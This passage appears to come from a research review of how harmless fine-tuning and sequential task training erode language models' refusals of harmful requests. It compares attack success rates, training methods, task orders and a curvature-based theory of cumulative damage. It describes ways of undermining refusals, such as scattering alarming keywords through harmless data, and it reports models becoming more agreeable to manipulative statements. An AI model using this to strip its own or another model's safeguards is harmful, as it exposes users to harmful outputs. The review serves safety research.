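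They argue that the change spreads only if the model initially refuses many of the training prompts and those prompts share no superficial feature that would let the model treat them as a special case. To separate the two conditions, they inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions, kept the harmless answers, and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the result.

| Keywords added to each instruction | Refused before training | ASR on harmful prompts after training |
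|---|---|---|
| Four, together at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, scattered | 91% | 69% |
| One, scattered | 33% | 11% |

When the keywords always came at the end, the model could apparently learn to ignore them there and keep its other refusals, but it couldn't use that rule when the keywords were scattered. Each result comes from one training run, and the ASR in this test counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so small differences mean little. The gap between 5 and 69 percent is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

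In another experiment, Wang and colleagues made four versions of the same 100 examples, with identical answers but instructions worded so that the model initially refused 6, 18, 49 or 88 percent of them. After training, the average harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. In a separate comparison, the same model scored 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

The experiments show convincingly that training on harmless answers can make a model comply with harmful requests. They explain less about the damage from ordinary datasets. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuses only about 3 percent of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so there are few refusals to reverse. The theory therefore predicts little damage, which is what Wang and colleagues found, but it does not easily explain the jump to 75.4 percent that Guo, Chen and colleagues saw when they adjusted all the weights.

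### A broken route from recognising harm to refusing

Guo, Chen and colleagues propose that almost any harmless data can cause the collapse if training on it moves the weights far enough. In their account, pretraining gives a model the ability to recognise harmful content, and safety training adjusts its last layers to turn that recognition into a refusal. Fine-tuning disrupts the refusal step but leaves the recognition intact.

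They decoded the model's internal state after each layer, as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of words that begin refusals with those of words that begin compliant answers. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. *DataShield* (2026) supports this finding. After harmless fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable in the models' internal states, but a measure of the tendency to comply had increased.

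To test cause and effect, Guo, Chen and colleagues copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9 percent of the lost advantage of refusal over compliance, but it was bound to restore nearly everything because the model calculates the first word of its reply almost directly from that state. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the later layers of the fine-tuned model were overriding an intact signal to refuse.

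They also measured how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. For a small change Δθ, the model's refusal behaviour moves by a KL divergence of about

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information for refusals. The largest eigenvalue of F, which they call the sharpness, gives the sensitivity in the worst direction. Safety training lowered the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, while the equivalent figure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

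The rise in sharpness may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Guo, Chen and colleagues estimated F from the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. Safety training makes refusals nearly certain and fine-tuning makes them uncertain again, so the sharpness would tend to fall and then rise whatever the mechanism. But this doesn't explain why it rose only in the last layers, so the measurements still somewhat support the idea that the damage is concentrated there.

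The fine-tuned models also became safer when made to start their responses with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the copy with 10,000 extra refusals, this cut the ASR from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without any change to the weights. Guo, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's safety-relevant knowledge survived. But Qi, Panda and colleagues showed that the same method works on base models that never had safety training, so the surviving knowledge may come from pretraining, and the test cannot show that anything from safety training remained.

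Under all three accounts, the model could still recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. The accounts differ on which feature of the data causes the damage. Some earlier researchers blamed a minority of examples whose gradients conflict with safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that avoiding such examples usually reduced the damage but still left an attack success rate above 52 percent in every case. Conflicting gradients therefore make the damage worse, but it can occur without them.

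Differences in how far the weights move may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Full fine-tuning may move them far enough that almost any new data disrupts the first words of a refusal. A short LoRA run moves them less, so refusals may survive unless the data trains directly against them. No one has tested this by running the keyword experiment with both methods.

### Six training methods compared

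The studies above mostly used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the answers it is given. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared it with five alternatives on the same tasks, using LoRA with the same settings throughout:

- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer one answer over another.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines that comparison with ordinary imitation of the preferred answer.
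- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs.
- Conditional fine-tuning puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model learns to link such behaviour to the request.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity. They then tested it with harmful prompts in five known jailbreak formats, which are designed to keep a model from refusing.

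All six training methods produced similar attack success rates (ASR) when models were fine-tuned on 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of GSM8K mathematics problems. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens the methods diverged, with ASR rising fastest under supervised fine-tuning and DPO and ending lowest under ORPO. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO gave an ASR of 8.7 percent and an accuracy of 60.0 percent on the mathematics problems, while inoculation prompting gave 9.3 percent and 73.5 percent. Across five models from three families, results grouped mainly by model at 25,000 tokens but had begun to group by training method by 400,000.

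A developer who compares methods in a short trial may therefore see no difference in safety and then get a large one in the full run. The ranking of the methods is much less certain. Averaged over all budgets and jailbreaks, the ASRs after mathematics training were:

| Method | Average ASR, mathematics |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 6.8% |
| Supervised | 8.5% |
| DPO | 9.1% |
| Conditional | 9.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% |
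| KL-regularised | 11.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning ranked second best and KL-regularised fine-tuning ranked last. This fits poorly with the claim that supervised fine-tuning is among the most damaging methods and that KL regularisation is protective. On the other three subjects, every method averaged between 10.8 and 12.4 percent, with margins of error of nearly 2 points. The divergence was clearest on mathematics, and the curve that Vennemeyer and colleagues use to illustrate it comes from a single jailbreak.

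The data also differed slightly, because the pairs for DPO and ORPO included unsafe answers marked as the ones to avoid. This gave both methods some extra safety training, which may have helped ORPO, although DPO gained little from it.

As well as changing refusals, fine-tuning made the models agree more with narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic statements. The increase was clear only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, and only with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable. A harmless run can therefore weaken one aligned behaviour and leave another mostly unchanged, and a method that protects refusals may not prevent changes in the model's character.

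### Do refusals fall further than general abilities?

Guo, Chen and colleagues measured refusals and general abilities in the same runs, which allows a direct test of whether aligned behaviour suffers disproportionately. The table shows their results for the unmodified Instruct models, averaged over two seeds. Each loss is the percentage fall from the starting score. The safety score is 100 minus the ASR, and the knowledge score is the MMLU score minus the 25 points expected from guessing.

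| Model and method | Alpaca examples | ASR before → after | Safety loss | MMLU before → after | Knowledge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 100 | 6.2 → 75.4 | 74% | 68.6 → 55.0 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 5,000 | 6.2 → 71.2 | 69% | 68.6 → 28.0 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 100 | 6.2 → 2.4 | none | 68.6 → 68.2 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 5,000 | 6.2 → 44.8 | 41% | 68.6 → 65.3 | 8% |
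| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 100 | 7.3 → 63.6 | 61% | 74.3 → 69.7 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 5,000 | 7.3 → 57.9 | 55% | 74.3 → 50.6 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 100 | 7.3 → 4.5 | none | 74.3 → 74.2 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 5,000 | 7.3 → 9.1 | 2% | 74.3 → 71.7 | 5% |

In the runs that did the most damage with the least data, refusals clearly fell further than knowledge. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, Qwen2.5 7B lost 61 percent of its safety and 9 percent of its knowledge. By 5,000 examples the gap had nearly closed, because knowledge kept falling and safety did not. Llama 3.1 8B had by then lost a larger share of its knowledge than of its safety, and its MMLU score was close to guessing.

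MMLU probably overstates the damage to Llama 3.1 8B in that last case. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, the model's score fell from 82.2 to 55.4 percent after 5,000 examples. The model lost 47 percent of its margin above the 25 percent expected from guessing, which is less than its loss of safety.

One reason for the early gap may be that most refusals begin with the same few words, so a single shift in the model's output probabilities can undo them all at once. The right answers to knowledge questions have no common opening, so the same shift would move the model towards the right answer on some questions and away from it on others.

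Another reason may be that models learn refusals late and from much less training, while general knowledge comes from trillions of tokens of pretraining. A fairer comparison would use an ability that the model had also learned recently. Guo, Chen and colleagues tried this by training the models on science questions or news articles and then on 100 Alpaca examples. The science test tells us little because both models already scored above 92 percent before the extra training. On news, Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.6 points from the news training and then lost 6.4 after the Alpaca examples, so it ended below its original score.

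Qwen2.5 7B gives the clearest comparison. Training on news articles raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and the 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it only to 37.9, erasing about a fifth of the gain. In a copy trained on 10,000 extra refusals, the same amount of Alpaca training raised the attack success rate from 0 to 67.5 percent, far above the 7.3 percent measured before the refusal training. In this case the refusals were much more fragile than what the model learned from the news articles, but one model and one set of articles are too little to establish a general rule.

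## What happens when tasks are added one after another?

Few studies measure safety after every task in a sequence, and the two that do so most fully have results that seem to conflict. In one, the damage accelerates over the first three tasks. In the other, the first task causes most of the damage on average, and later tasks sometimes undo part of it.

### Five domains in a row

Guo and colleagues extended their training of Llama 2 7B chat on medicine, law and programming by adding finance and science, with 5,000 examples per domain. They compared SafeAnchor, the protective method they were testing, with ordinary LoRA training on the same sequence. Their safety score averages three percentages: the share of 200 harmful prompts that the model refuses, its truthfulness on TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions), and 100 minus its bias score on BBQ (questions that invite stereotyped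 answers). The table shows the results for ordinary LoRA training, averaged over five seeds.

| After training on | Safety score | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | | |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 1.08 |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 0.81 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 17.9 | 0.73 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 0.46 |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 0.38 |

Measured in points, the losses grow until the third domain and then shrink. Guo and colleagues describe the first three steps as accelerating. They say the losses later slow because the model keeps refusing about 20 percent of harmful prompts, so its refusal rate has little room left to fall.

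The evidence that the losses accelerate is weaker than it looks. The second loss exceeds the first by 3.7 points, but the third exceeds the second by only 1.1. Scores at each stage varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the errors at different stages are independent, the two differences have standard errors of about 2.0 and 2.3 points, so noise could easily produce the 1.1-point difference and might produce the 3.7-point one.

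The choice of domains could also explain the result, because programming may do more damage than medicine wherever it comes in the sequence. An appendix gives final scores for all six orders of the first three domains. These range from 40.5 to 44.9, so the total damage hardly depended on the order. However, intermediate scores are given for only one order, and the final scores don't show how much damage each stage did.

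The log-odds column is a rough guide because it treats the composite score as if it were a single rate. On that scale, the first loss is the largest. If the score could not fall below 20, and the log-odds measured its position between 20 and 100, the five losses would be 1.13, 0.91, 0.95, 0.80 and 1.06, which is roughly constant and still shows no acceleration.

The floor is also a doubtful explanation for the slowing. Two partly protected versions of the model lost less from training on finance and science than from training on programming, yet they finished at 54.3 and 50.9, far above 20. Finance and science may be milder than the other domains, or the damage per domain may decline as more are added.

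### Doubts about the composite score

A starting score of 91.4 is hard to reconcile with its formula. The three parts would have to add up to 274.2, so truthfulness would have to be at least 74.2 percent even with a perfect refusal rate and no measured bias. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports TruthfulQA scores of only 38 to 40 percent in three newer models after ordinary fine-tuning.

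That gap alone does not prove an error, because fine-tuning may have lowered the newer models' scores and researchers score TruthfulQA in more than one way. But Guo and colleagues also report 91.4 in an appendix as the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts. If 91.4 is the refusal rate, truthfulness would have to be at least 82.8 percent for the composite to be 91.4 as well.

The final composite score of 24.9 is also odd. Its three parts must add up to 74.7, so if refusals were at the supposed floor of 20 percent and truthfulness at 38, the bias score would have to be about 83 out of 100. A model that had only become worse at answering would tend to guess without favouring any group, which would not produce such a high bias score. The appendix also gives the same average score on the domain tests, 62.7, after the medicine, law and programming stages, although the model had trained on only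 one of those subjects by the end of the medicine stage.

These problems don't make it likely that the model stayed safe. Mistral 7B fell almost as far in the same experiment, from 88.7 to 39.2 after three domains, and other groups have found large losses using other measures. But the problems do make small differences between successive losses too unreliable to support a claim of acceleration.

### Three tasks in every order

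Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide a better test. They trained the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks, with 5,000 examples each: completing Python code, summarising German news articles and answering science questions. They measured the ASR after every stage, for all six possible orders.

All 12 sequences ended with a higher ASR than they started with. Averaging the ASR at each stage across the six task orders largely evens out the differences between tasks.

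| Tasks trained | Mistral 7B, average ASR | Change | Llama 3 8B, average ASR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1% | | 5.8% | |
| 1 | 64.3% | +12.2 | 23.2% | +17.4 |
| 2 | 70.8% | +6.5 | 29.7% | +6.5 |
| 3 | 68.7% | −2.1 | 33.5% | +3.8 |

The added damage shrinks at each stage in both models. The same pattern holds in log-odds, which, averaged over the orders, rise by 1.49, 0.42 and 0.15 on Llama, and by 0.51 and 0.30 on Mistral before falling by 0.09. None of the 12 sequences had ASR increases that grew at every stage.

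The effects in these results were not superadditive, since training on all three tasks raised the ASR by less than the sum of each task's effect when it came first. On Llama, code alone raised the ASR by 24.6 points, summaries by 22.9 and science questions by 4.6, for a total of 52.1. Training on all three raised it by 46.2 points in the most damaging order and by 27.7 in the average order. On Mistral, the separate effects add up to about 37 points, while the most damaging order raised the ASR by 24.2. Neither total would have brought the ASR near 100 percent, so a ceiling cannot explain the shortfall.

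In 2 of the 12 sequences, the first two tasks together raised the attack success rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Llama's rate rose 33 points, from 5.8 to 38.8 percent, after fine-tuning on summaries and then questions, while the separate effects add up to 27.5 points. Mistral's rose about 23 points after code and then questions, compared with a sum of 20. When the effects are measured in log-odds, the Llama excess disappears but the Mistral excess remains. Both excesses are small and come from single runs.

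Changing the random seed affected ASR much less than changing the task order. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three seeds, and the final ASR had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama. Across orders, the final ASR ranged from 57.9 to 76.2 percent on Mistral and from 19.6 to 52.1 percent on Llama. In a separate check, they grouped the examples into batches differently and ran about 10 percent more training steps, which moved the average ASR by up to 3.3 points. The changes at the third stage are about that size, so it is safest to conclude that the third task added little on average, not that it helped one model and hurt the other.

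They also trained Gemma 2 9B on all six orders. Its ASR rose from 2.1 percent to between 5.8 and 15.4 percent, with an average of 8.5. The average rise of 6.4 percentage points was the smallest of the three models, compared with 16.6 for Mistral and 27.7 for Llama. But in log-odds, Gemma's average rose by about 1.5, twice Mistral's 0.7, while Llama's rose by 2.1. Gemma gave few harmful answers partly because it started from a low rate.

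Over-refusal also fell. On one set of prompts, the rate dropped from 72.4 to 12.3 percent for Llama and from 13.0 to 4.0 percent for Mistral. The training weakened refusals in general, which was partly an improvement for Llama.

### How the effect of a task depends on its position

The table below shows the average change in ASR, in points, when each task came first, second or third.

| Task | Model | First | Second | Third |
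|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Mistral 7B | +7.1 | −2.5 | −11.9 |
| Code | Llama 3 8B | +24.6 | +6.7 | −8.3 |
| Summaries | Mistral 7B | +16.2 | +10.4 | −0.6 |
| Summaries | Llama 3 8B | +22.9 | +5.8 | +2.5 |
| Science questions | Mistral 7B | +13.3 | +11.7 | +6.0 |
| Science questions | Llama 3 8B | +4.6 | +7.1 | +17.3 |

Only science questions did more damage the later they were added, and only on Llama. They raised the attack success rate from 5.8 to 10.4 percent when they came first, but when they came last they raised it from 30.4 to 43.3 percent in one order and from 30.4 to 52.1 percent in another. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that a task's effect depends on the training that came before it.

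Much of that gap comes from the percentage scale. In log-odds, the questions added 0.63 when they came first, 0.19 and 0.45 when they came second, and 0.56 and 0.91 when they came last. The average over the four later positions is 0.53, slightly less than the 0.63 they added to the original model. Only the jump to 52.1 percent looks larger than expected from its starting point, and it comes from a single run.

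Code shows the clearest dependence on position, and it was less harmful later in the sequence. Training on code made both original models less safe, but it lowered the ASR of models that had already trained on the other two tasks. On Mistral, the ASR fell from 72.9 to 57.9 percent when code followed questions and summaries. Rescaling the ASR cannot turn a rise into a fall, so this interaction is real if the measurements are sound. A second seed on Mistral gave a similar ranking, with an average final ASR of 74.8 percent when questions came last, 70.6 percent when summaries did and 66.9 percent when code did.

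Each task may pull the ASR towards a particular level, whatever came before. Llama's ASR after training on code was between 19.6 and 30.4 percent in all its sequences, although it had ranged from 5.8 to 38.8 percent just before. After training on summaries, it was between 22.1 and 33.8 percent. If each task simply added to the damage, the ASR after code should have been much higher when code came third than when it came first, but it was lower. Llama's results for science questions don't fit this explanation well, since the ASR after them ranged from 10.4 to 52.1 percent.

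A lower ASR may not mean that refusals came back. A model just trained on code completion might answer a harmful request with a useless fragment, which a judge would label harmless. Refusal rates after each stage would show whether refusals had returned, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested over-refusal only at the start and end of each sequence.

### More rounds, or more objectives?

Training in several stages can do substantial damage even when every stage uses the same task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples into three portions and trained on them one after another. The ASR rose by a total of 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, close to the average rises for sequences of three different tasks, which used three times as many examples.

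The number of rounds may matter in itself. On Mistral, one round on 5,000 code examples raised the ASR by 7.1 points, less than half as much as the three smaller rounds did. On Llama, the single round did slightly more damage than the three. Because each sequence was run with only one seed and the two models disagree, the Mistral result justifies little more than repeating the control with equal amounts of data.

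### Safety first or safety last

Customers usually fine-tune a model after its developer has finished the safety training. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, tested whether that order is worse than the reverse. They trained the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a capability task, one after the other. They did this in both orders for nine pairs of tasks, with three seeds each.

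The capability tasks were questions about science or common sense. The three safety tasks were to label statements about minority groups as toxic or not (ToxiGen), answer questions without stereotyping (BBQ), and respond gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). Ung and colleagues measured forgetting as the fall in a task's score after the model trained on the other task in the pair.

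In all nine pairs, the safety task lost more than the capability task when each was trained first. Safety tasks lost 17.9 points on average, and capability tasks lost 3.8. BBQ had the largest loss, falling 46.9 points after training on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

Measuring the losses in percentage points exaggerates the contrast between safety and capability tasks, because the safety scores had further to fall. The models scored above 90 percent on the safety tasks ToxiGen and BBQ after learning them, but only about 61 percent on the capability task CommonsenseQA 2, a set of yes/no questions on which guessing earns about 50 percent. Training on ToxiGen afterwards lowered the CommonsenseQA 2 score to 51.8 percent, erasing 84 percent of its margin over guessing. In the reverse order, ToxiGen lost 92 percent of its margin. For BBQ and CommonsenseQA 2, comparing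 margins reverses the result, because CommonsenseQA 2 lost 67 percent of its margin and BBQ only 21 percent. The safety task still lost more in the other eight pairs.

Answer format may explain much of the pattern. BBQ scores collapsed after training on the two capability tasks that also ask for the letter of the best answer, but fell much less after the yes/no task. ToxiGen scores fell 38 points after the yes/no task, which also has two possible answers, but only 4 to 7 points after the others. Ung and colleagues suggest that a shared format helps a model keep what it learned. That might be true of some capability tasks, but their results for the safety tasks suggest that tasks interfere most when they use the same kind of answer for different purposes.

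These tasks also differ quite a bit from refusing harmful requests. Ung and colleagues avoided the chat version of the model because its refusals would have complicated the comparison. SaFeRDialogues, in which the model writes its own replies, is the closest task to ordinary chat behaviour, and its score fell by only 2.8 points on average. The experiment is good evidence that order can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that safety training is fragile specifically because it concerns safety.

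The losses were uneven across groups of people. Ung and colleagues call the gap between one group's loss and the average loss "biased forgetting". On ToxiGen, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever capability task followed. Jewish and Native American people were also among the five worst-affected of the 13 groups. In the most uneven pair of tasks, accuracy fell 10.1 points more for the worst-affected group than it did on average.

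Of nine BBQ categories, age and disability were consistently among the four worst affected, while religion was among the four least affected. Muslims are a religious group, so the ranking depends on the dataset and doesn't show that any group's protection is always the most fragile. But a model's overall score can hide a much larger loss for some of the people the safety training was meant to protect.

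### Longer sequences and newer models

The five domains used by Guo and colleagues appear to be the longest sequence with a published safety score at every stage. *TRACE* (2023), the benchmark from which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took their three tasks, has eight tasks, including code, mathematics and texts in several languages. After training on the whole sequence, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model solved 2 percent of the GSM8K mathematics problems, down from 28.8 percent. It also became worse at following instructions. Comparing the start with the end shows that a long sequence can do severe damage, but not whether the damage accelerated along the way.

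Bach and colleagues trained three newer models on four datasets in turn: Dolly's everyday instructions, GSM8K, medical exam questions and a reading comprehension test. With ordinary LoRA training, the ASR averaged over the four stages was 36.7 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, 44.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.6 percent for Qwen3 4B. The standard deviations were 13.6, 22.5 and 7.7 points, which they attribute mainly to differences between stages. The ASR must therefore have changed a lot during training, but the averages do not show whether it rose or fell.

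They also changed the order on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping Dolly first. They published results in the new orders for a version that trains on a random selection of the examples, but not for ordinary training. That version's average ASR was 31.9 percent in the original order, 7.8 percent with the medical questions before the mathematics, and 15.5 percent with reading comprehension moved to second place. This is consistent with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's finding that order can matter far more than Guo and colleagues reported, although an average over stages also depends on how early the most damaging dataset comes.

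The scores on GSM8K show stage by stage how an ordinary skill fares in such a sequence.

| Model | GSM8K after mathematics | After medicine | After reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4% | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.6% | 44.1% | 40.4% |

All three models lost the most when trained on the medical questions. Two of them then regained most or all of that loss when trained on reading comprehension, even though that dataset had no mathematics exercises to relearn from. Qwen3 4B kept falling, but by much less than before. As with refusals, which task comes next seems to matter more than how many came before it.

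### Reinforcement learning one domain at a time

Developers of commercial and open models also train in sequence, and some report little loss. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account, describing models that NVIDIA built from the pretrained Qwen3 8B and 14B. After supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA ran five rounds of reinforcement learning, or training on rewards. The first round rewarded responses that people prefer, and the later rounds rewarded following precise instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and repairing software, in that order.

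Wang, Lee and colleagues say that later rounds "rarely degrade" performance in earlier domains and sometimes improve it. They report how the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on 13 tests changed between supervised fine-tuning and the end of the sequence, and all 13 rose. The score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat answers, rose 17.9 points, even though four rounds followed the one on human preferences. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, rose 19.4 points, with three rounds following the one on instruction-following. General knowledge scores rose by about a point, though no round targeted general knowledge.

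These gains are measured from before the first round of reinforcement learning, so they could hide some forgetting. For example, if the preference round had raised Arena-Hard by 22 points and later rounds had lowered it by 4, the result would still be a net gain of 18. The developers also chose the order and tuned each round to produce a good final model, while the experiments above applied the same recipe to every task. A successful sequence shows that large losses are avoidable, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen in an arbitrary sequence.

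Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to more domains in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the next version of the model, and again describe the method as remarkably resistant to forgetting. But they added a step that trains the model to imitate the strongest intermediate version for each domain, to recover losses that can occur "in increasingly complex RL environments". They also trained some groups of tasks jointly where the tasks interfered little. This suggests that regressions became enough of a problem to need a remedy as the range of tasks grew. However, a wider range also brings harder tasks, so the paper does not isolate the effect of the number of tasks.

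Other developers plan for interference between rounds from the start. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a method that compares each new weight update with the changes made in earlier rounds, to limit updates that would reverse them. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), another NVIDIA model, the developers ran the main stage of reinforcement learning on all its tasks jointly, partly to prevent losses on individual tasks. They then trained software engineering separately, because it was slow, and put human preferences last. The first Nemotron-Cascade had put human preferences first, so the order varies even within one company.

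The main results for both Nemotron-Cascade models cover mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following, but not refusals of harmful requests. Both models had safety examples in their supervised fine-tuning data, but we can't tell from good scores on the other tests whether they still refused such requests after later training. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, models refused harmful requests less often even though their scores on earlier tasks fell by only about 2 points on average from their peaks.

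NVIDIA has released the first model's weights at each stage. *Coopshift* (2026) uses seven of these checkpoints, from the pretrained model to the one trained on software repair, to study how willingness to cooperate changes with training. Running a set of harmful prompts through the same checkpoints would show directly how safety changes over five rounds of reinforcement learning, in a model built for use rather than for an experiment on forgetting.

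## Why might a later objective do more damage than an earlier one?

In experiments on sequences of tasks, some later tasks did more damage than earlier ones and others did less. Under the simplest theory of forgetting, a later objective does extra damage if it pushes the model further in a direction that already weakened the aligned behaviour, and it undoes damage if it pushes the model back. A theory from 2026 predicts that the damage within a single run grows with the fourth power of training time, but its proof has a gap and its experiments don't test the exponent. Theories of linear models mostly predict that the damage shrinks.

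### The cost of a small change in the weights

Let L(θ) be the loss on an aligned behaviour, such as the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the refusals its developers want. Suppose safety training ends at the weights θ*, and later training moves them by D. For a small D,

L(θ* + D) − L(θ*) ≈ ∇L(θ*)·D + ½ DᵀHD

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope of L changes from place to place. If safety training really reached a minimum of L, the slope ∇L(θ*) is zero and only the second term remains. The weights then sit at the bottom of a bowl, where a small move in any direction costs little at first.

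If the model's answers at θ* also follow the intended distribution exactly, H equals the Fisher information F, and the added loss is the KL divergence between the old answers and the new ones. This gives the formula that Guo, Chen and colleagues applied to refusals:

added loss ≈ ½ DᵀFD

To calculate F, a researcher samples answers from the model, takes the gradient v of each answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, and averages the matrices vvᵀ. DᵀFD is therefore the average of (v·D)², which is roughly the mean squared change D causes in the log-probabilities of the model's answers. Some directions in weight space change these probabilities a lot, but many hardly change them.

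This formula is not specific to safety. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used the same kind of second-order approximation to study how networks forget a first task while learning a second.

### Own terms and cross terms

If n objectives move the weights by δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ, then D is the sum of these updates and the added loss splits into two parts:

½ DᵀFD = Σᵢ ½ δᵢᵀFδᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ δᵢᵀFδⱼ

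The first part has n own terms, each the loss that one update would cause by itself. The second has n(n−1)/2 cross terms, one for every pair of updates. Ten objectives have 10 own terms and 45 cross terms, so the cross terms can easily determine the total.

In an example model with three equally sensitive directions, the added loss is 100 times the squared length of D. Each update has length 0.1, so its own term is 100 × 0.1² = 1.

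| How the updates relate | Each cross term | Loss after one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Slightly aligned (cosine 0.2) | 0.4 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Same direction | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 120 degrees apart in a plane | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As described earlier, damage grows linearly when the updates are at right angles and quadratically when they point in the same direction. When three updates are 120 degrees apart, the second adds no damage and the third returns the model to where it started.

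Even weak alignment between updates matters in a long sequence. If every pair of updates has a cosine of c and each update's own term is a, the nth update adds a(1 + 2(n−1)c) to the loss. With c = 0.1, the tenth update adds 2.8 times as much loss as the first.

The formula also limits the joint loss from several updates. If two updates would cause losses a and b on their own, their joint loss lies between (√a − √b)² and (√a + √b)². Losses of 1 and 4, which sum to 5, give a joint loss between 1 and 9. The joint loss is therefore at most twice the sum of the separate losses for two objectives, and at most n times the sum for n objectives. If the first update causes no loss on its own, its cross terms are all zero, so it can't make later updates more damaging.

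The combined damage depends on how the updates line up in the sensitive directions, which may differ from how they line up overall. Suppose a model has one sensitive weight and one that has no effect on refusals. The updates (0.1, 5) and (0.1, −5) point in almost opposite directions, but both move the sensitive weight by 0.1. Together they move it by 0.2 and cause four times the loss of either one.

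Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*, derived a similar split of the average forgetting over all earlier tasks. Their cross term multiplies the newest update by a measure of how far the weights have already drifted from each old solution. They assume that training on each task ends near a minimum and that the solutions to different tasks lie close together. They warn that the second assumption fails more easily than the first and that researchers often don't check it.

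The formula also treats the updates as fixed. In sequential fine-tuning, training on the second objective starts from different weights, so the same data may produce a different update than it would have on the original model.

### Quadratic loss, steady loss of refusals

This loss can grow faster than linearly while the attack success rate grows only linearly. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95 percent of the time, and three successive objectives lower that to 90, 85 and 80 percent. The KL divergence from the original behaviour is then 0.017, 0.051 and 0.094. It rises by 0.017, 0.034 and 0.043, so the loss accelerates even though the refusal rate falls by 5 percentage points each time.

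A later objective can do more damage because KL divergence is flat where two distributions coincide, so the first shift barely increases it. Several equal pushes in the same direction can therefore raise the log-odds of compliance by the same amount each time, while the loss, measured by KL divergence, grows with the square of the number of pushes.

### Do different objectives push the same way?

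A later objective might do more damage partly because most harmless datasets make a model more likely to open its response with something other than a refusal. Bach and colleagues also draw on a 2024 theory of "elasticity", in which any disturbance lets a model rebound towards its pretrained behaviour. In that theory, each dataset's pull is proportional to its size and to how far the model has moved from it in KL divergence. Since the pretraining data is much larger than the safety data, most later training would tend to pull the model away from its safety training.

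Elasticity, the pull back towards a model's behaviour before safety training, could make the first few updates push in the same direction. But the pull weakens as the model gets closer to that earlier behaviour, which implies that the damage levels off.

Refusals also seem to depend on relatively few directions. Guo, Chen and colleagues calculated the 64 largest eigenvalues of F in each part of Llama 3.1 8B. The most sensitive direction in each part accounted for 49 percent of the total for refusals, compared with 27 percent for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 72 and 22 percent. If one direction dominates, two updates that both disturb refusals must push either the same way or opposite ways along it. The cross terms will then be large, but they could be positive or negative.

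These directions need not belong to safety alone. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the idea that safety has its own directions. If safety shares them with other behaviour, it would be harder to keep ordinary training from changing them.

### The quartic law

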